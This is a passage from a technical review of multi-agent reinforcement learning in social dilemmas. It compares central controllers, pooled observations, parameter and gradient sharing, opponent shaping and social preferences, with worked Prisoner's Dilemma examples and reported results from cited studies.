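A central critic uses every agent's observations, but only during training. Agents can also share observations while they act. They can pool them, so that each agent sees what all of them see but still chooses its own action. Or a central controller can receive all the observations and choose every agent's action. Many methods combine pooled observations with central control, but the two affect a social dilemma differently.

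### Seeing everything and choosing everything

Pooling observations cannot help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both learners already see everything and still learn to defect. A controller that maximises the sum of the payoffs chooses mutual cooperation, which totals 6, over the other outcomes, which total 4, 4 and 2. This removes the dilemma by definition, because the agents no longer choose for themselves. But a controller that maximised only agent 1's payoff would make agent 1 defect and agent 2 cooperate, for payoffs of 4 and 0.

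A controller that could only recommend actions would not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Recommendations form a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by ignoring its own. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that computers can find such equilibria in polynomial time, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium is probably much harder. But an agent told to cooperate gains 1 by defecting, so the only advice both agents would follow is to defect.

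Observations can matter more when agents meet repeatedly and can respond to each other's past behaviour. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) reviews experiments with people in which cooperation rates were typically between 50% and 75% when players could see three to six of a partner's past actions. Pooled observations could also let learning agents see each other's past actions, but the agents would still have to learn to reciprocate.

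### Why private observations make planning hard

For a team with a common reward, pooling observations makes the best policy easier to compute. If every acting agent sees the full state, the team faces a multi-agent Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, joint actions, transition probabilities and one reward. Zhao, Gao and Li (2026) argue in *Bridging MARL to SARL* that the boundaries between agents then don't affect which decision is best. A single-agent algorithm can treat each joint action as one action.

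If each agent sees only part of the state, the usual model is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It adds a set of possible observations for each agent and the probability of each combination of observations. Each agent's policy maps its own history to its actions. A POMDP is the version with a single decision-maker, so it also describes a controller that receives all the agents' observations but cannot see the whole state.

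| Information available when acting | Model | Difficulty of finding the best policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The full state | MDP | P-complete |
| All observations, in one place | POMDP | PSPACE-complete |
| Each agent's own observations | Dec-POMDP | NEXP-complete with two or more agents |

These results apply when the number of steps is fixed and smaller than the number of states. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013), a conference paper that is older than its online date, proved the last one. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NEXP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the NEXP-complete problems are the hardest of these. P and NEXP provably differ, so no polynomial-time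 algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP. Exact methods probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case, whereas exponential time is enough for a POMDP.

The gap is widest when the agents' observations together reveal the state but no agent's observation does so alone. Pooling turns this problem into an MDP, which can be solved in polynomial time. Without pooling, it is NEXP-complete for three or more agents, and the 2002 journal version of the paper extended the hardness result to two agents.

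In the proof, the difficulty comes from private observations. The environment picks two squares on a large grid and shows one to each of two agents. Each agent names a type of tile for its square, and the team loses 1 if the two tiles break the rules, for example by putting two incompatible types side by side. If the agents pool their observations, they see both squares and only need to name two tiles that fit the rules. With private observations, neither agent knows which square the other has seen, so each must decide in advance on a tile for every square. The team is certain to avoid the loss only if both agents follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid.

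The environment reveals the squares' positions one binary digit at a time. A grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares therefore takes only 40 steps, but the agents' plan has to cover more than a million squares. Doubling the length of each side adds four steps and quadruples the number of squares.

These theorems describe worst cases, so they do not predict how much a learning team would gain from pooling. Amato remarks that most real problems are too large to solve optimally anyway, and *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies special classes of decentralised problems that take only polynomial time. If the number of steps is unlimited, pooling may not even make the problem solvable, because no algorithm can solve every POMDP of that kind either.

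### Two million joint actions

A central controller has a simpler planning problem but must choose among far more actions. Seven agents with eight actions each have 8^7 = 2,097,152 joint actions, and eight agents have almost 17 million. A controller that learns a separate value for each joint action needs an output for every one of them. An MDP can be solved in time polynomial in its size, but that size includes the list of joint actions, so it grows exponentially with the number of agents.

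A factored policy avoids listing every joint action. One network reads all the observations and outputs a separate set of action probabilities for each agent, which takes 7 × 8 = 56 outputs. Each agent's action is then a separate random draw, so this is equivalent to pooling observations without choosing the actions jointly.

A factored policy, in which each agent draws its action separately, can represent the best joint action by giving each agent's part of it a probability of 1, but learning may not reach that policy. Suppose both agents in the Climb Game choose action 2, for a reward of 7, and the trainer moves 10% of the probability to action 1, which gives a reward of 11 if both choose it. A controller with a probability for each joint action can put the whole 10% on both agents choosing action 1, which raises the average reward to 7.4. If the agents draw separately, when one switches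 to action 1 the other usually doesn't, and the team gets −30, so the average drops to 0.4. Moving more probability to action 1 lowers the average further until each agent chooses it about 47% of the time.

*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training agents on 25 repetitions of the Climb Game, with 30 runs of each method. Two controllers that chose joint actions consistently reached the maximum total reward of 275. A factored policy consistently settled on the pair of actions with a reward of 7, for a total of 175. The game has no observations to pool, so the difference must come from how the methods choose actions and learn.

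### Choosing one agent at a time

A controller can also choose the actions in sequence, taking account of those it has already chosen:

π(a1, …, an | o) = π(a1 | o) · π(a2 | o, a1) · … · π(an | o, a1, …, an−1)

Here o stands for all the observations. This form can represent any distribution over joint actions, and with seven agents the controller still evaluates only 56 options per step. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem*, Wen, Kuba and colleagues (2022) built such a controller, the Multi-Agent Transformer, from a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

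The method relies on a theorem that splits the advantage of a joint action into one term per agent, with each term taking the earlier agents' choices as given. If both agents in the Climb Game act at random, the average reward is −3.4. When agent 1 chooses action 1, the expected reward falls to −6.3, so its term is −2.9. When agent 2 then also chooses action 1, the reward rises to 11, so its term is 17.3. The two terms add up to 14.4, the advantage of the joint action.

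If every agent chooses an action with a positive term, the joint action is better than average but may not be the best. At this stage, only action 3 has a positive term for agent 1, and the most agent 2 can then achieve is 6. Agent 1 has to try action 1 again after agent 2 has learned how to respond to it.

Zhao and colleagues describe the same weakness and add that results depend on which agent goes first. Their method first computes a "consensus", a list of numbers that summarises a plan for the team. Each agent then acts on its own observation and this consensus, so the order no longer matters. The method beat the Multi-Agent Transformer, MAPPO and other baselines in most of nine tasks from StarCraft II, simulated robotics and football. After further training it was best in all nine, although the extra training makes that comparison less fair.

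The consensus is a fixed function of the observations, so the agents' actions at each step are still separate random draws, as in a factored policy. In the Climb Game, where the observation never changes, this controller could face the same difficulty as the factored one. The controller's results are good evidence for the whole design, but they do not show that a consensus solves the problem of getting agents to switch actions together.

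Choosing actions in sequence also moves some of the complexity from the actions to the states. Aso-Mollar and Onaindia (2025), in *An Efficient Approach for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Problems*, trained a supervisor that assigns one agent's action at a time. For six agents with five actions each, the supervisor chooses among 5 options at each step instead of 15,625. But its input includes the actions assigned so far, so each state of the environment becomes 19,531 states for the supervisor. They expected a neural network to handle many states better than many actions.

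In each of the nine tasks, the supervisor achieved the best possible reward in at least one of 100 test episodes, but its average was often much worse. With four cars at a traffic junction, its best episode scored −0.34 and its average was −1,860, mainly because of collisions. The supervisor was not compared with a controller that chooses whole joint actions, so it is unclear how much of these results came from choosing actions in sequence.

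### A central dispatcher for a thousand drivers

Ride-hailing companies already assign drivers centrally, so dispatch is a natural test for a central controller. Zhao and Li (2025), in *Triple-BERT*, calculate that 1,000 drivers and 10 orders allow about 10^30 joint assignments. Their network reads the state of every driver and order and scores each driver–order pair. An optimisation step then finds the set of pairs with the highest combined score in which no order goes to two drivers. This avoids having the network evaluate all 10^30 assignments.

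In a simulation based on taxi trips in Manhattan, the Triple-BERT dispatcher earned about 12% more reward than the best earlier method, served 4.3% more orders and cut pickup times by 22%. Those gains may not all come from central control. The strongest competitor also had a central component, and its network had only 23,000 parameters, compared with Triple-BERT's 16 million. The reward also changed from individual to common partway through training.

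The dispatcher also needed an initial phase of decentralised learning, without which training failed to converge. Treating each driver as a separate agent in this phase gave the network many more examples to learn from. Zhao and Li acknowledge that their system is more vulnerable to a single point of failure than one in which drivers decide for themselves.

### Changing the information but not the reward

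Bhustali and colleagues separated the two kinds of centralisation more cleanly in a maintenance problem. Four agents each look after one component, which may be undamaged, badly damaged or failed. Each agent does nothing, inspects its component or repairs it at every step. The system works if at least k of the four components work. The agents share one cost covering repairs, inspections and the risk of system failure. There are only 81 joint actions, so a planning algorithm that knows the exact model can compute a near-optimal central policy for comparison.

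The table gives the cost of the best of ten training runs, so lower is better. All three learning methods used information from every agent during training.

| Who sees and who chooses | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near-optimal planner | 50.4 | 138.6 | 303.9 | 747.5 |
| One controller sees and chooses everything | 50.8 | 141.7 | 312.6 | 750.2 |
| Agents see everything but choose separately | 53.8 | 144.5 | 311.4 | 749.6 |
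| Agents see their own component and choose separately | 53.6 | 146.4 | 310.5 | 748.8 |

When one working component was enough (k = 1), the controller's cost was 0.8% above the planner's, compared with 6.8% for agents that pooled their observations and 6.3% for agents that did not. Pooling alone lowered the cost only at k = 2, by 1.3%. At k = 3 and k = 4, the controller did slightly worse than both groups of agents, probably because it had more to learn and gained little from coordinating.

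At k = 4 every component has to work, so each agent can maintain its own without considering the others. At k = 1 the best plan is to maintain components 1 and 2, which are cheap to repair, and let the other two fail, so the agents have to agree on which of them will do the maintenance. In their best run, agents with pooled observations maintained only component 2.

Agents that saw only their own components coordinated without communicating. Agents 1 and 2 each repaired its component every five steps, at different times, although neither could see the other or a clock. Each agent's estimate of its component's condition worsened predictably after a repair, so it worked as a timer.

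Clean Up resembles the k = 1 case in that a few of the seven agents can clean for everyone, so a controller might help there even after the agents share a reward. But the maintenance agents were a team from the start, so the maintenance experiment measures coordination, not the removal of a dilemma. It is also small, and the size of the gap in larger systems is unknown.

### When observations travel as messages

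Agents in separate places must send messages to pool their observations. If they can send messages freely and every message arrives instantly and intact, they have the same information as a central controller. Xiao (2022), in *Macro-Action-Based Multi-Agent/Robot Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, says that fast, perfect communication is generally difficult and expensive to achieve.

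Delay makes observations out of date. In the maintenance problem, component 1 stays undamaged from one step to the next with probability 0.82. If a correct report that it is undamaged arrives three steps late, the probability that it is still undamaged is only 0.82³ ≈ 0.55. A controller can allow for this uncertainty, but it cannot respond to damage before the report of it arrives.

Lost messages cause more trouble in larger groups. Suppose each message gets through 95% of the time, independently of the others. A controller then receives every observation in 70% of steps with seven agents, but in fewer than 1% with a hundred. Its instructions to the agents can also be lost, so with seven agents, all the observations and instructions get through in only 49% of steps.

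An agent that receives no instruction needs its own policy, so private observations become a problem again. *CoFlow* (2026) describes a method with two modes that suit this situation. One plans for all the agents from their pooled observations. In the other, each agent uses its own observation, with the missing information about its teammates masked, and predicts what they will do.

Bandwidth limits how much agents can send. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), an agent's partial view of Clean Up covers 15 by 15 squares with seven yes-or-no features each, or 1,575 bits. Seven agents would send a controller about 11,000 bits per step, which is very little for a modern network, but camera images would take far more. If agents send their observations to each other instead, the number of messages per step rises from 42 with seven agents to 9,900 with a hundred. *ACPO* (2026) gives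 the communication required and the number of joint actions as reasons why central control is impractical for systems such as power grids.

Agents can save bandwidth by sending summaries, such as whether the river is dirty, but then they have to work out what to send and when. Goldman and Zilberstein found that sharing information can improve performance, but it did not reduce the worst-case complexity of any class of problem they studied. This is probably because agents still have to plan with private information between messages.

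A common reward gives agents a reason to send accurate messages. With individual rewards, agents learn to send whatever messages raise their own reward, just as they learn any other action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the slope stays at −1 even if an agent promises to cooperate. In Clean Up, an agent in the orchard might even learn to report that a clean river is dirty, if that sent another agent to clean it.

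## What does sharing gradients or parameters do?

A gradient measures how much a payoff changes when each parameter of a policy changes slightly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma each policy has one parameter, so the gradient is a single slope. The slope with respect to agent 1's parameter, p1, is −1 for agent 1's payoff, +3 for agent 2's and +2 for their sum. People use "gradient sharing" for four practices, and only one of them changes the slope agent 1 follows from −1 to +2 when the agents keep their individual rewards.

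| Practice | What it needs during training | Slope in p1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passing gradients through messages | One trainer with access to the sender's and receiver's networks | −1 |
| Sharing one set of parameters | Compatible networks and someone to pool the updates | −1 |
| Following the gradient of the summed reward | Every agent's reward | +2 |
| Predicting another learner's next update | The other agent's parameters, payoffs and learning rule, or estimates of them | −1 |

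### Passing gradients through messages

Agents that have to invent their own code face an awkward start. A useful message earns nothing until the receiver can interpret it, and the receiver has no reason to attend to messages that mean nothing yet. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this with differentiable inter-agent learning, or DIAL:

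1. During training, the sender's network outputs a real number. The trainer adds noise, squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 and feeds it into the receiver's network.
2. The receiver acts, and the trainer computes the error in its prediction of future reward.
3. Backpropagation, the usual procedure for tracing an error back to the weights that caused it, continues through the message into the sender's network.
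4. After training, the sender transmits a single bit, which is 1 if its output is above zero.

The noise pushes messages towards the two extremes, so rounding them to a bit loses little.

In one test, two agents each saw a handwritten digit, exchanged one bit per step for four steps, and then had to name each other's digit. DIAL agents worked out a binary code for the digits, but agents that learned their messages by trial and error, as ordinary actions, failed.

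All these agents had a common reward. With individual rewards, DIAL would leave the slope at −1, because the receiver's gradient reaches only the weights that produce messages, and p1 is not a message. DIAL might still make agents more truthful. If messages are trained only on the receiver's prediction errors, the sender's update does not include any gain from a false report about the river. Foerster and colleagues did not test this in a social dilemma.

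### Sharing one set of parameters

With parameter sharing, all agents run copies of one network, and the trainer updates it with every agent's experience. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues note in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021) that this greatly reduces the number of parameters to train and shortens training. With seven agents, for example, the shared network also gets seven times as much experience as each agent's own network would.

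Sharing helps most when agents need to behave alike. Copies of one network use the same code for messages from the start, whereas separate networks have to learn it independently. Foerster and colleagues tested this with a riddle in which prisoners can communicate only through a light switch. With four prisoners, trial-and-error learners with separate networks did no better than agents that could not communicate.

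The dilemma remains when agents share parameters but train with the usual policy-gradient update. If both agents cooperate with the same probability p, each earns (1 − p) + 3p = 1 + 2p, which has a slope of +2. The usual update credits each agent's reward only to that agent's own action and treats the other agent's action as part of the environment. Each agent therefore contributes a gradient of −1, and the average is also −1. The trainer gets +2 only by crediting each agent's reward to both agents' actions, which gives the same update as a common reward.

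In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models on individual rewards against copies of themselves, and these models also came to defect in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Identical policies and the division of labour

Suppose two agents see the same thing and exactly one of them should clean. If they share a policy that cleans with probability q, exactly one cleans with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1/2. With seven agents and two cleaning jobs, the best shared q is 2/7, and exactly two agents clean only 32% of the time, whereas separate policies can have the right number of agents clean every time in both cases.

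The common remedy is to add a label to each agent's input, so that one network can learn a different role for each agent, such as cleaning for agent 3. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) call this agent indication and prove in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that it allows learning to converge to optimal policies. They also extend it to agents with different observations and actions. In Clean Up, an agent's position already partly distinguishes it from the others, since an agent by the river sees different squares from one in the orchard.

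A network that can represent every role may still have trouble learning them all. *Prism* (2026) found that separate networks did better than full sharing in simulated robots whose body parts are separate agents. The parts all receive the same observation but have different jobs. In tasks where agents mostly do the same thing, such as attacking the nearest enemy, how fast the shared policy learns matters more.

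*Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines a related case, a single task that requires different behaviour in different phases. A shared network performed worse as phases were added, while the performance of separate networks stayed stable. Making the shared network wider or deeper did not close the gap. The gradients from different phases were close to perpendicular, so combining them seems to have weakened the learning signal from each phase more than it created conflict between phases.

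Sharing a policy can also help early in training but hurt later. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes a language-model team with a searcher and a generator. A shared policy performed slightly better at first, but separate policies then overtook it and kept widening their lead.

A shared policy can still divide labour. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that a single language-model policy learned, from a collective reward, to assign roles to instances of itself. In software tasks, the share of builders fell by 25.8 percentage points over training, while the shares of leads and reviewers rose by 11.5 and 13.5 points. The assigned role presumably works as a label here.

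As a compromise, Christianos and colleagues propose grouping agents automatically by their abilities and goals and sharing parameters only within each group. This might not help in Clean Up, where the difficulty is that some agents have to clean even though they all have the same abilities and goals.

### Following the gradient of the summed reward

Mixing the gradients of the two agents' payoffs has the same effect as reward exchange with the same weights, because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients.

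Agent 1 can estimate the +3 from its own actions and agent 2's rewards, so agent 2 only needs to share its rewards, not a gradient. A method in this family offers something new only if it does more than take a weighted average.

*Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes altruistic gradient adjustment (AgA), which tries to avoid the problems of following either individual or group gradients alone. Agents that follow their own gradients tend to reach outcomes that are bad for the group. Agents that follow the group's gradient may do well in total, but one agent can earn very little during training.

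Their formula uses losses, which are negative rewards, so learners move in the opposite direction to the update:

update = ξc + λ·(ξ + Hc·ξc)

Here ξ contains each agent's gradient of its own loss, ξc contains the gradients of the group's loss, and Hc is the matrix of second derivatives of the group's loss. The number λ controls the adjustment. One update goes as follows:

1. Compute ξ from the individual rewards and ξc from the group's.
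2. Compute Hc·ξc, which is the gradient of half the squared length of ξc. Moving against it shrinks ξc, and so leads towards a fixed point, where the group's gradient is zero.
3. Check what kind of fixed point is nearby. A stable one is the bottom of a valley in the group's loss, and an unstable one is the top of a hill. The product ξc·(Hc·ξc) is positive near the first and negative near the second.
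4. Give λ the sign of that product multiplied by ξ·(Hc·ξc) + |Hc·ξc|².
5. Add the terms and pass the result to an ordinary optimiser.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ξ is +1 and ξc is −2 for each agent. The summed payoff has no curvature, so Hc is zero, which makes the sign in step 4 zero and removes the adjustment. This leaves only the summed gradient, which is a slope of +2 in reward terms.

To see how curvature affects the adjustment, suppose the group's loss has a second derivative of 0.1 in each probability. Then Hc·ξc is −0.2 and the bracket in the formula is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Step 4 gives a negative λ, so if its size is 1, the update is −2 − 0.8 = −2.8. Agent 1 moves towards cooperation faster than under the summed gradient. But its own gradient enters with the sign reversed, so in this case AgA pushes the agent harder against its own interest, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of taking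 individual interests into account.

### What the guarantee and the experiments support

Li and colleagues prove that, near a fixed point of the group's objective, the adjustment turns the update towards the point if it is stable and away if it is unstable. The proof uses the derivative at λ = 0, so it covers small adjustments, but λ = 100 did best in most of the experiments. The result also doesn't limit how much an individual agent can lose, or determine which fixed point the agents reach.

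The simplest experiment is a public goods game. Two players each decide how much of a budget of 1 to contribute, and the game multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and splits them equally. Contributing 1 returns only 0.75 to the contributor but raises the total by 0.5. Li and colleagues ran each method 50 times for at most 100 steps:

| Gradient followed | Total reward (maximum 3) | Equality (maximum 1) |
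| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual | 2.32 | 0.92 |
| Summed | 2.81 | 0.94 |
| AgA | 2.90 | 0.96 |

The summed reward already favours full contribution from every starting point, so AgA's lead over it probably comes from speed. AgA took 1,389 steps across the 50 runs, compared with 3,252 for the summed gradient. But each step took about 2.6 times as long, so AgA's total running time was slightly higher, at 1,035 milliseconds against 910.

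In a five-agent version of Clean Up, AgA earned a total of 105, about 56% more than the runner-up. It also won 92.6% of battles in a StarCraft scenario where ten units each earned reward for their own damage, compared with about 69% for the runner-up. I would not credit these large gaps entirely to the gradient adjustment.

 

The methods also differed in other ways. In Clean Up and Harvest, AgA's group loss included an extra term to promote equality. The selfish agents had separate networks, while the agents in every other method shared one, so the selfish agents differed from the rest in both their objective and their parameter sharing. Each result in those two games is based on three runs.

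*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) independently tested AgA in modified SocialJax environments with four agents, and the results were less favourable. Agents trained with AgA struggled to learn in Clean Up. In Harvest, AgA beat the methods that rely on individual rewards but not FCGrad, Kim and Sycara's own method.

### Refusing to trade one reward for another

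FCGrad uses two gradients for each agent, one for its own return and one for the group's average return. If they point in broadly the same direction, the agent follows a weighted average of the two. If they conflict, the agent takes the gradient of whichever return is lower and removes the part that would reduce the other. Kim and Sycara prove that a small enough step then lowers neither return. Under further assumptions, including that conflicts keep recurring, all the agents' returns converge to the same value.

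In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the slope of agent 1's own return is −1 and the slope of the average return is +1. These are exactly opposed, so when FCGrad removes the conflicting part, the update is zero and p1 stays at its starting value. FCGrad therefore prevents a drift towards defection but cannot produce cooperation here, because cooperating in a single round lowers the agent's own return, and FCGrad excludes updates that do so. A network with many parameters allows more possible updates, some of which may raise one return without lowering the other.

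In Clean Up, FCGrad's average return was close to that of agents trained on the group's reward, but it was split much more evenly. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents earn the same, was 0.22 instead of 0.56. A plain weighted average of the two gradients gave 0.27, so most of the improvement did not depend on the conflict rule. FCGrad also requires relatively little sharing, since each agent needs the others' rewards but not their observations or parameters.

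### Predicting another learner's update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, leave every agent selfish. Their method, LOLA, has agent 1 maximise its payoff as it will be after agent 2's next update. This adds a correction to agent 1's slope:

(∂V1/∂p2) × (∂²V2/∂p1∂p2) × η

The first factor is agent 1's gain from a higher p2, the second is the effect of p1 on agent 2's slope, and η is the size of agent 2's learning step. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the first factor is 3, but the second is zero, because agent 2's slope is −1 whatever agent 1 does. LOLA therefore leaves agent 1's slope at −1.

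The correction can matter once an agent can respond to the other's behaviour. Suppose agent 2 moves first, and agent 1 cooperates with probability q if agent 2 did and never otherwise. The payoffs become

V1 = 1 − q·p2 + 3·p2 and V2 = 1 − p2 + 3·q·p2

An ordinary learner lowers q because its slope in q is −p2. But agent 2's slope is now 3q − 1, which depends on q, so LOLA adds (3 − q) × 3 × η to agent 1's slope. With p2 = 0.5, q = 0.2 and η = 0.1, that slope changes from −0.5 to −0.5 + 0.84 = +0.34. Agent 1 therefore learns to reciprocate, and once q passes 1/3, agent 2 gains by cooperating.

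Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in an endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation pays −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Over 50 runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98. When a LOLA agent met an ordinary learner, it earned −1.28 and its partner −1.54, so an agent that predicts its partner's learning can also take advantage of that partner.

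These results assume that each agent can read the other's parameters. In the Coins game, LOLA agents with that access picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour, they did so about 60% of the time, closer to ordinary learners, which collect coins indiscriminately.

Later methods tackle LOLA's other weaknesses. *COLA* (2022) points out that two LOLA agents misjudge each other, since each assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner. Piche and colleagues note that LOLA's cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for large networks. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, avoid the second derivatives. They replace agent 1's advantage at step t with

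A1(t) + β·γ·A2(t) × (the discounted sum of agent 1's earlier advantages)

where β sets the strength of the extra term. If the interaction has gone well for agent 1, it becomes more likely to repeat actions that benefit agent 2. If it has gone badly, it becomes less likely to. In a one-shot game there are no earlier advantages, so this term is zero too. The trainer needs both agents' advantages, but the finished policy runs without them.

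In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a network to act as the learning rule itself. Once trained, the network uses only the agent's own payoffs and experience, including the opponent's moves that the agent has seen. It achieved the best average score in a tournament of five games. Training it still required shared payoff information, though, because in 40% of the training the rule played against itself and both sides received a common reward, the average of their payoffs.

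Repeated play can sometimes produce cooperation with a much simpler setup. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), selfish gradient learners defected in pairs but learned to cooperate in a population whose members had different learning rates.

### Honest reports and trusted updates

Agents with separate owners have to rely on what the others report, and an agent can gain by reporting falsely. Suppose agent 1's cooperation still lowers its own payoff by 1 but now raises agent 2's by only 0.5. The true summed slope is −0.5, so agent 1 should defect. If agent 2 claims a benefit of 3, agent 1 computes a slope of +2 and learns to cooperate, which raises agent 2's payoff by 0.5 but lowers the total.

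Pooled parameters have a similar weakness. If six agents send an update of +2 and a seventh sends −20, the average is about −1.1, so one agent has reversed the direction of learning for all seven. Whoever combines the updates could limit the size of each one, but the others must then trust them to apply the limit fairly. Sharing a network also gives each owner a copy of the policy the others use.

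LOLA gives agents the opposite incentive, to conceal their parameters and learning rules, because revealing them makes it easier for a partner to steer their learning. When only one agent steers, it scores higher than its partner (−1.28 against −1.54 above).

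## Can agents learn to cooperate without seeing each other's rewards?

Like a common reward, most alternatives to it require every agent's individual reward. They add a social preference, a term that depends on how the other agents are doing, to each agent's own reward.

### Three preferences and the rewards they need

The simplest preference is benevolence, which adds a multiple of the other agents' average reward to an agent's own reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial agents have this preference, and reward exchange creates the same incentives.

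Inequity aversion penalises differences instead. Hughes and colleagues adapted it from a model of human behaviour by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. Agent i learns from

u(i) = r(i) − α·(average of max(r(j) − r(i), 0)) − β·(average of max(r(i) − r(j), 0))

where the averages run over the other agents j, α sets the penalty for being behind, and β sets the penalty for being ahead. In a Markov game, rewards arrive at different steps, so the agents compare running totals in which older rewards count for less. Each agent receives every other agent's running total at every step.

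In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose α = 0 and β = 1/2. An agent that defects against a cooperator earns 4 but loses 2 for being ahead by 4, so it would do better to cooperate and earn 3. Against a defector, it still does better to defect, so inequity aversion has turned the game into a Stag Hunt. The slope in p1 becomes 2·p2 − 1, so two agents that start with a 0.9 probability of cooperating learn to cooperate, and two that start at 0.4 learn to defect.

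Hughes and colleagues found that aversion to being ahead helped most in Clean Up, where an agent can reduce its lead by cleaning, but only when a large part of the group had this aversion. Aversion to being behind helped most in Harvest, where agents could fine each other with a beam. A single agent with this aversion was enough to protect the apples, though the fines greatly reduced the group's reward.

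Social value orientation comes from social psychology. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, describe a distribution of rewards by an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

The angle is 0° if the agent gets all the reward, 45° if it earns as much as the others on average, and 90° if it gets none. Each agent has a target angle and learns from its own reward minus a weight w times the distance between the target and actual angles.

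If w is above 4/π (about 1.27, with angles in radians), a target of 45° again turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, and a target of 90° makes cooperation dominant. The results in Clean Up followed this pattern. Populations with a target of 45° had a collective return of about 1, while those with a target of 90° reached 564. However, McKee and colleagues tuned w only on the 90° agents.

McKee and colleagues also trained populations with mixed targets. In Clean Up, those with an average target of 75° reached 1,939, which they attribute to diversity. But they trained no uniform population at 75°, so the gain may come from the average target instead. The only average they tested with both mixed and uniform populations was 45°, where both earned almost nothing.

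Later designs still need other agents' rewards. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) combines altruism and fairness in one formula that takes every agent's future return as an input.

### Private rewards and false reports

An agent's reward is a number in its training code, so other agents may see it eat an apple but can't see how much reward its designer assigned to the apple. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose point out in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that makers of autonomous vehicles have no reason to report their objectives to one another.

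Some methods rely on agents reporting their rewards. In DRIVE, a method by Altmann and colleagues, an agent whose step went at least as well as expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported reward, and both adjust their rewards by the difference. If a defector earns 4 and its only neighbour averages 0, the defector's reward falls by 4 and the neighbour's rises by 4. DRIVE needs no central party, but it depends on honest reports, because this defector could avoid the adjustment by reporting 0.

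Exaggeration can pay too, as in the earlier example where agent 2 overstated its benefit from agent 1's cooperation.

### What honest reports cost

Mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people with private information, offers a remedy. Under a scheme that Theodore Groves published in 1973, each owner reports what every possible outcome is worth to it. An operator picks the outcome with the highest reported total and pays owner i

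(the other owners' total reported value for that outcome) − h(i)

where h(i) may depend on the others' reports but not on owner i's. The payment makes owner i's own gain equal to the group's gain, apart from h(i), which it cannot influence. It therefore does best to report truthfully, so that the operator maximises the right total.

Suppose the operator decides only whether agent 1 cooperates, h(i) is zero, and all values are relative to defection. Agent 1's cost of cooperating is 1. If agent 2's owner claims a benefit of 3 when the true benefit is 0.5, agent 1 cooperates and agent 2's owner pays 1, so the owner loses 0.5 by lying.

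The operator has to subsidise the scheme when everyone is honest. If the benefit really is 3, agent 2's owner pays 1, but agent 1's owner receives 3. Each ends up 2 better off, and the operator must supply the other 2. With n owners and no h(i), the subsidy is n − 1 times the group's total gain. Charging each owner through h(i) can recover the money, but some owners may then prefer to stay out. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that for a trade between two parties with overlapping ranges of private values, no scheme can guarantee an efficient outcome, voluntary participation and no subsidy all at once.

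Learning agents add further difficulties, because an owner would have to value every joint policy the operator might choose, and the operator would have to find the best one. Training only approximates the best joint policy, so an owner might gain from a false report that happens to steer the search toward a policy that owner prefers. Owners can also collude by exaggerating their reports together. The operator needs the power to choose all the policies and collect the payments.

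### Judging others by one's own rewards

Mohamed and colleagues avoid reports altogether. During training, each agent receives every other agent's observations and actions, but only its own reward. The agents share no networks and send no messages. Agent i trains as follows:

1. It fits a model that predicts its own reward from its observation, its action and its next observation.
2. It applies this model to agent j's observations and actions, which gives an estimate of what agent i would have earned in agent j's place.
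3. It uses these estimates in a standard social preference.

If all agents receive rewards for the same events in the same way, the estimate approximates agent j's true reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, self-reference would let agent 1 work out V2 from its own experience, without access to agent 2's reward. Adding V2 to V1 would then change the slope of agent 1's objective from −1 to +2.

The model needs examples of rewards to learn from. An agent that only cleans the river would eventually forget the reward for eating an apple, so each agent keeps up to 2,048 of its own rewarded steps and continues to train on them.

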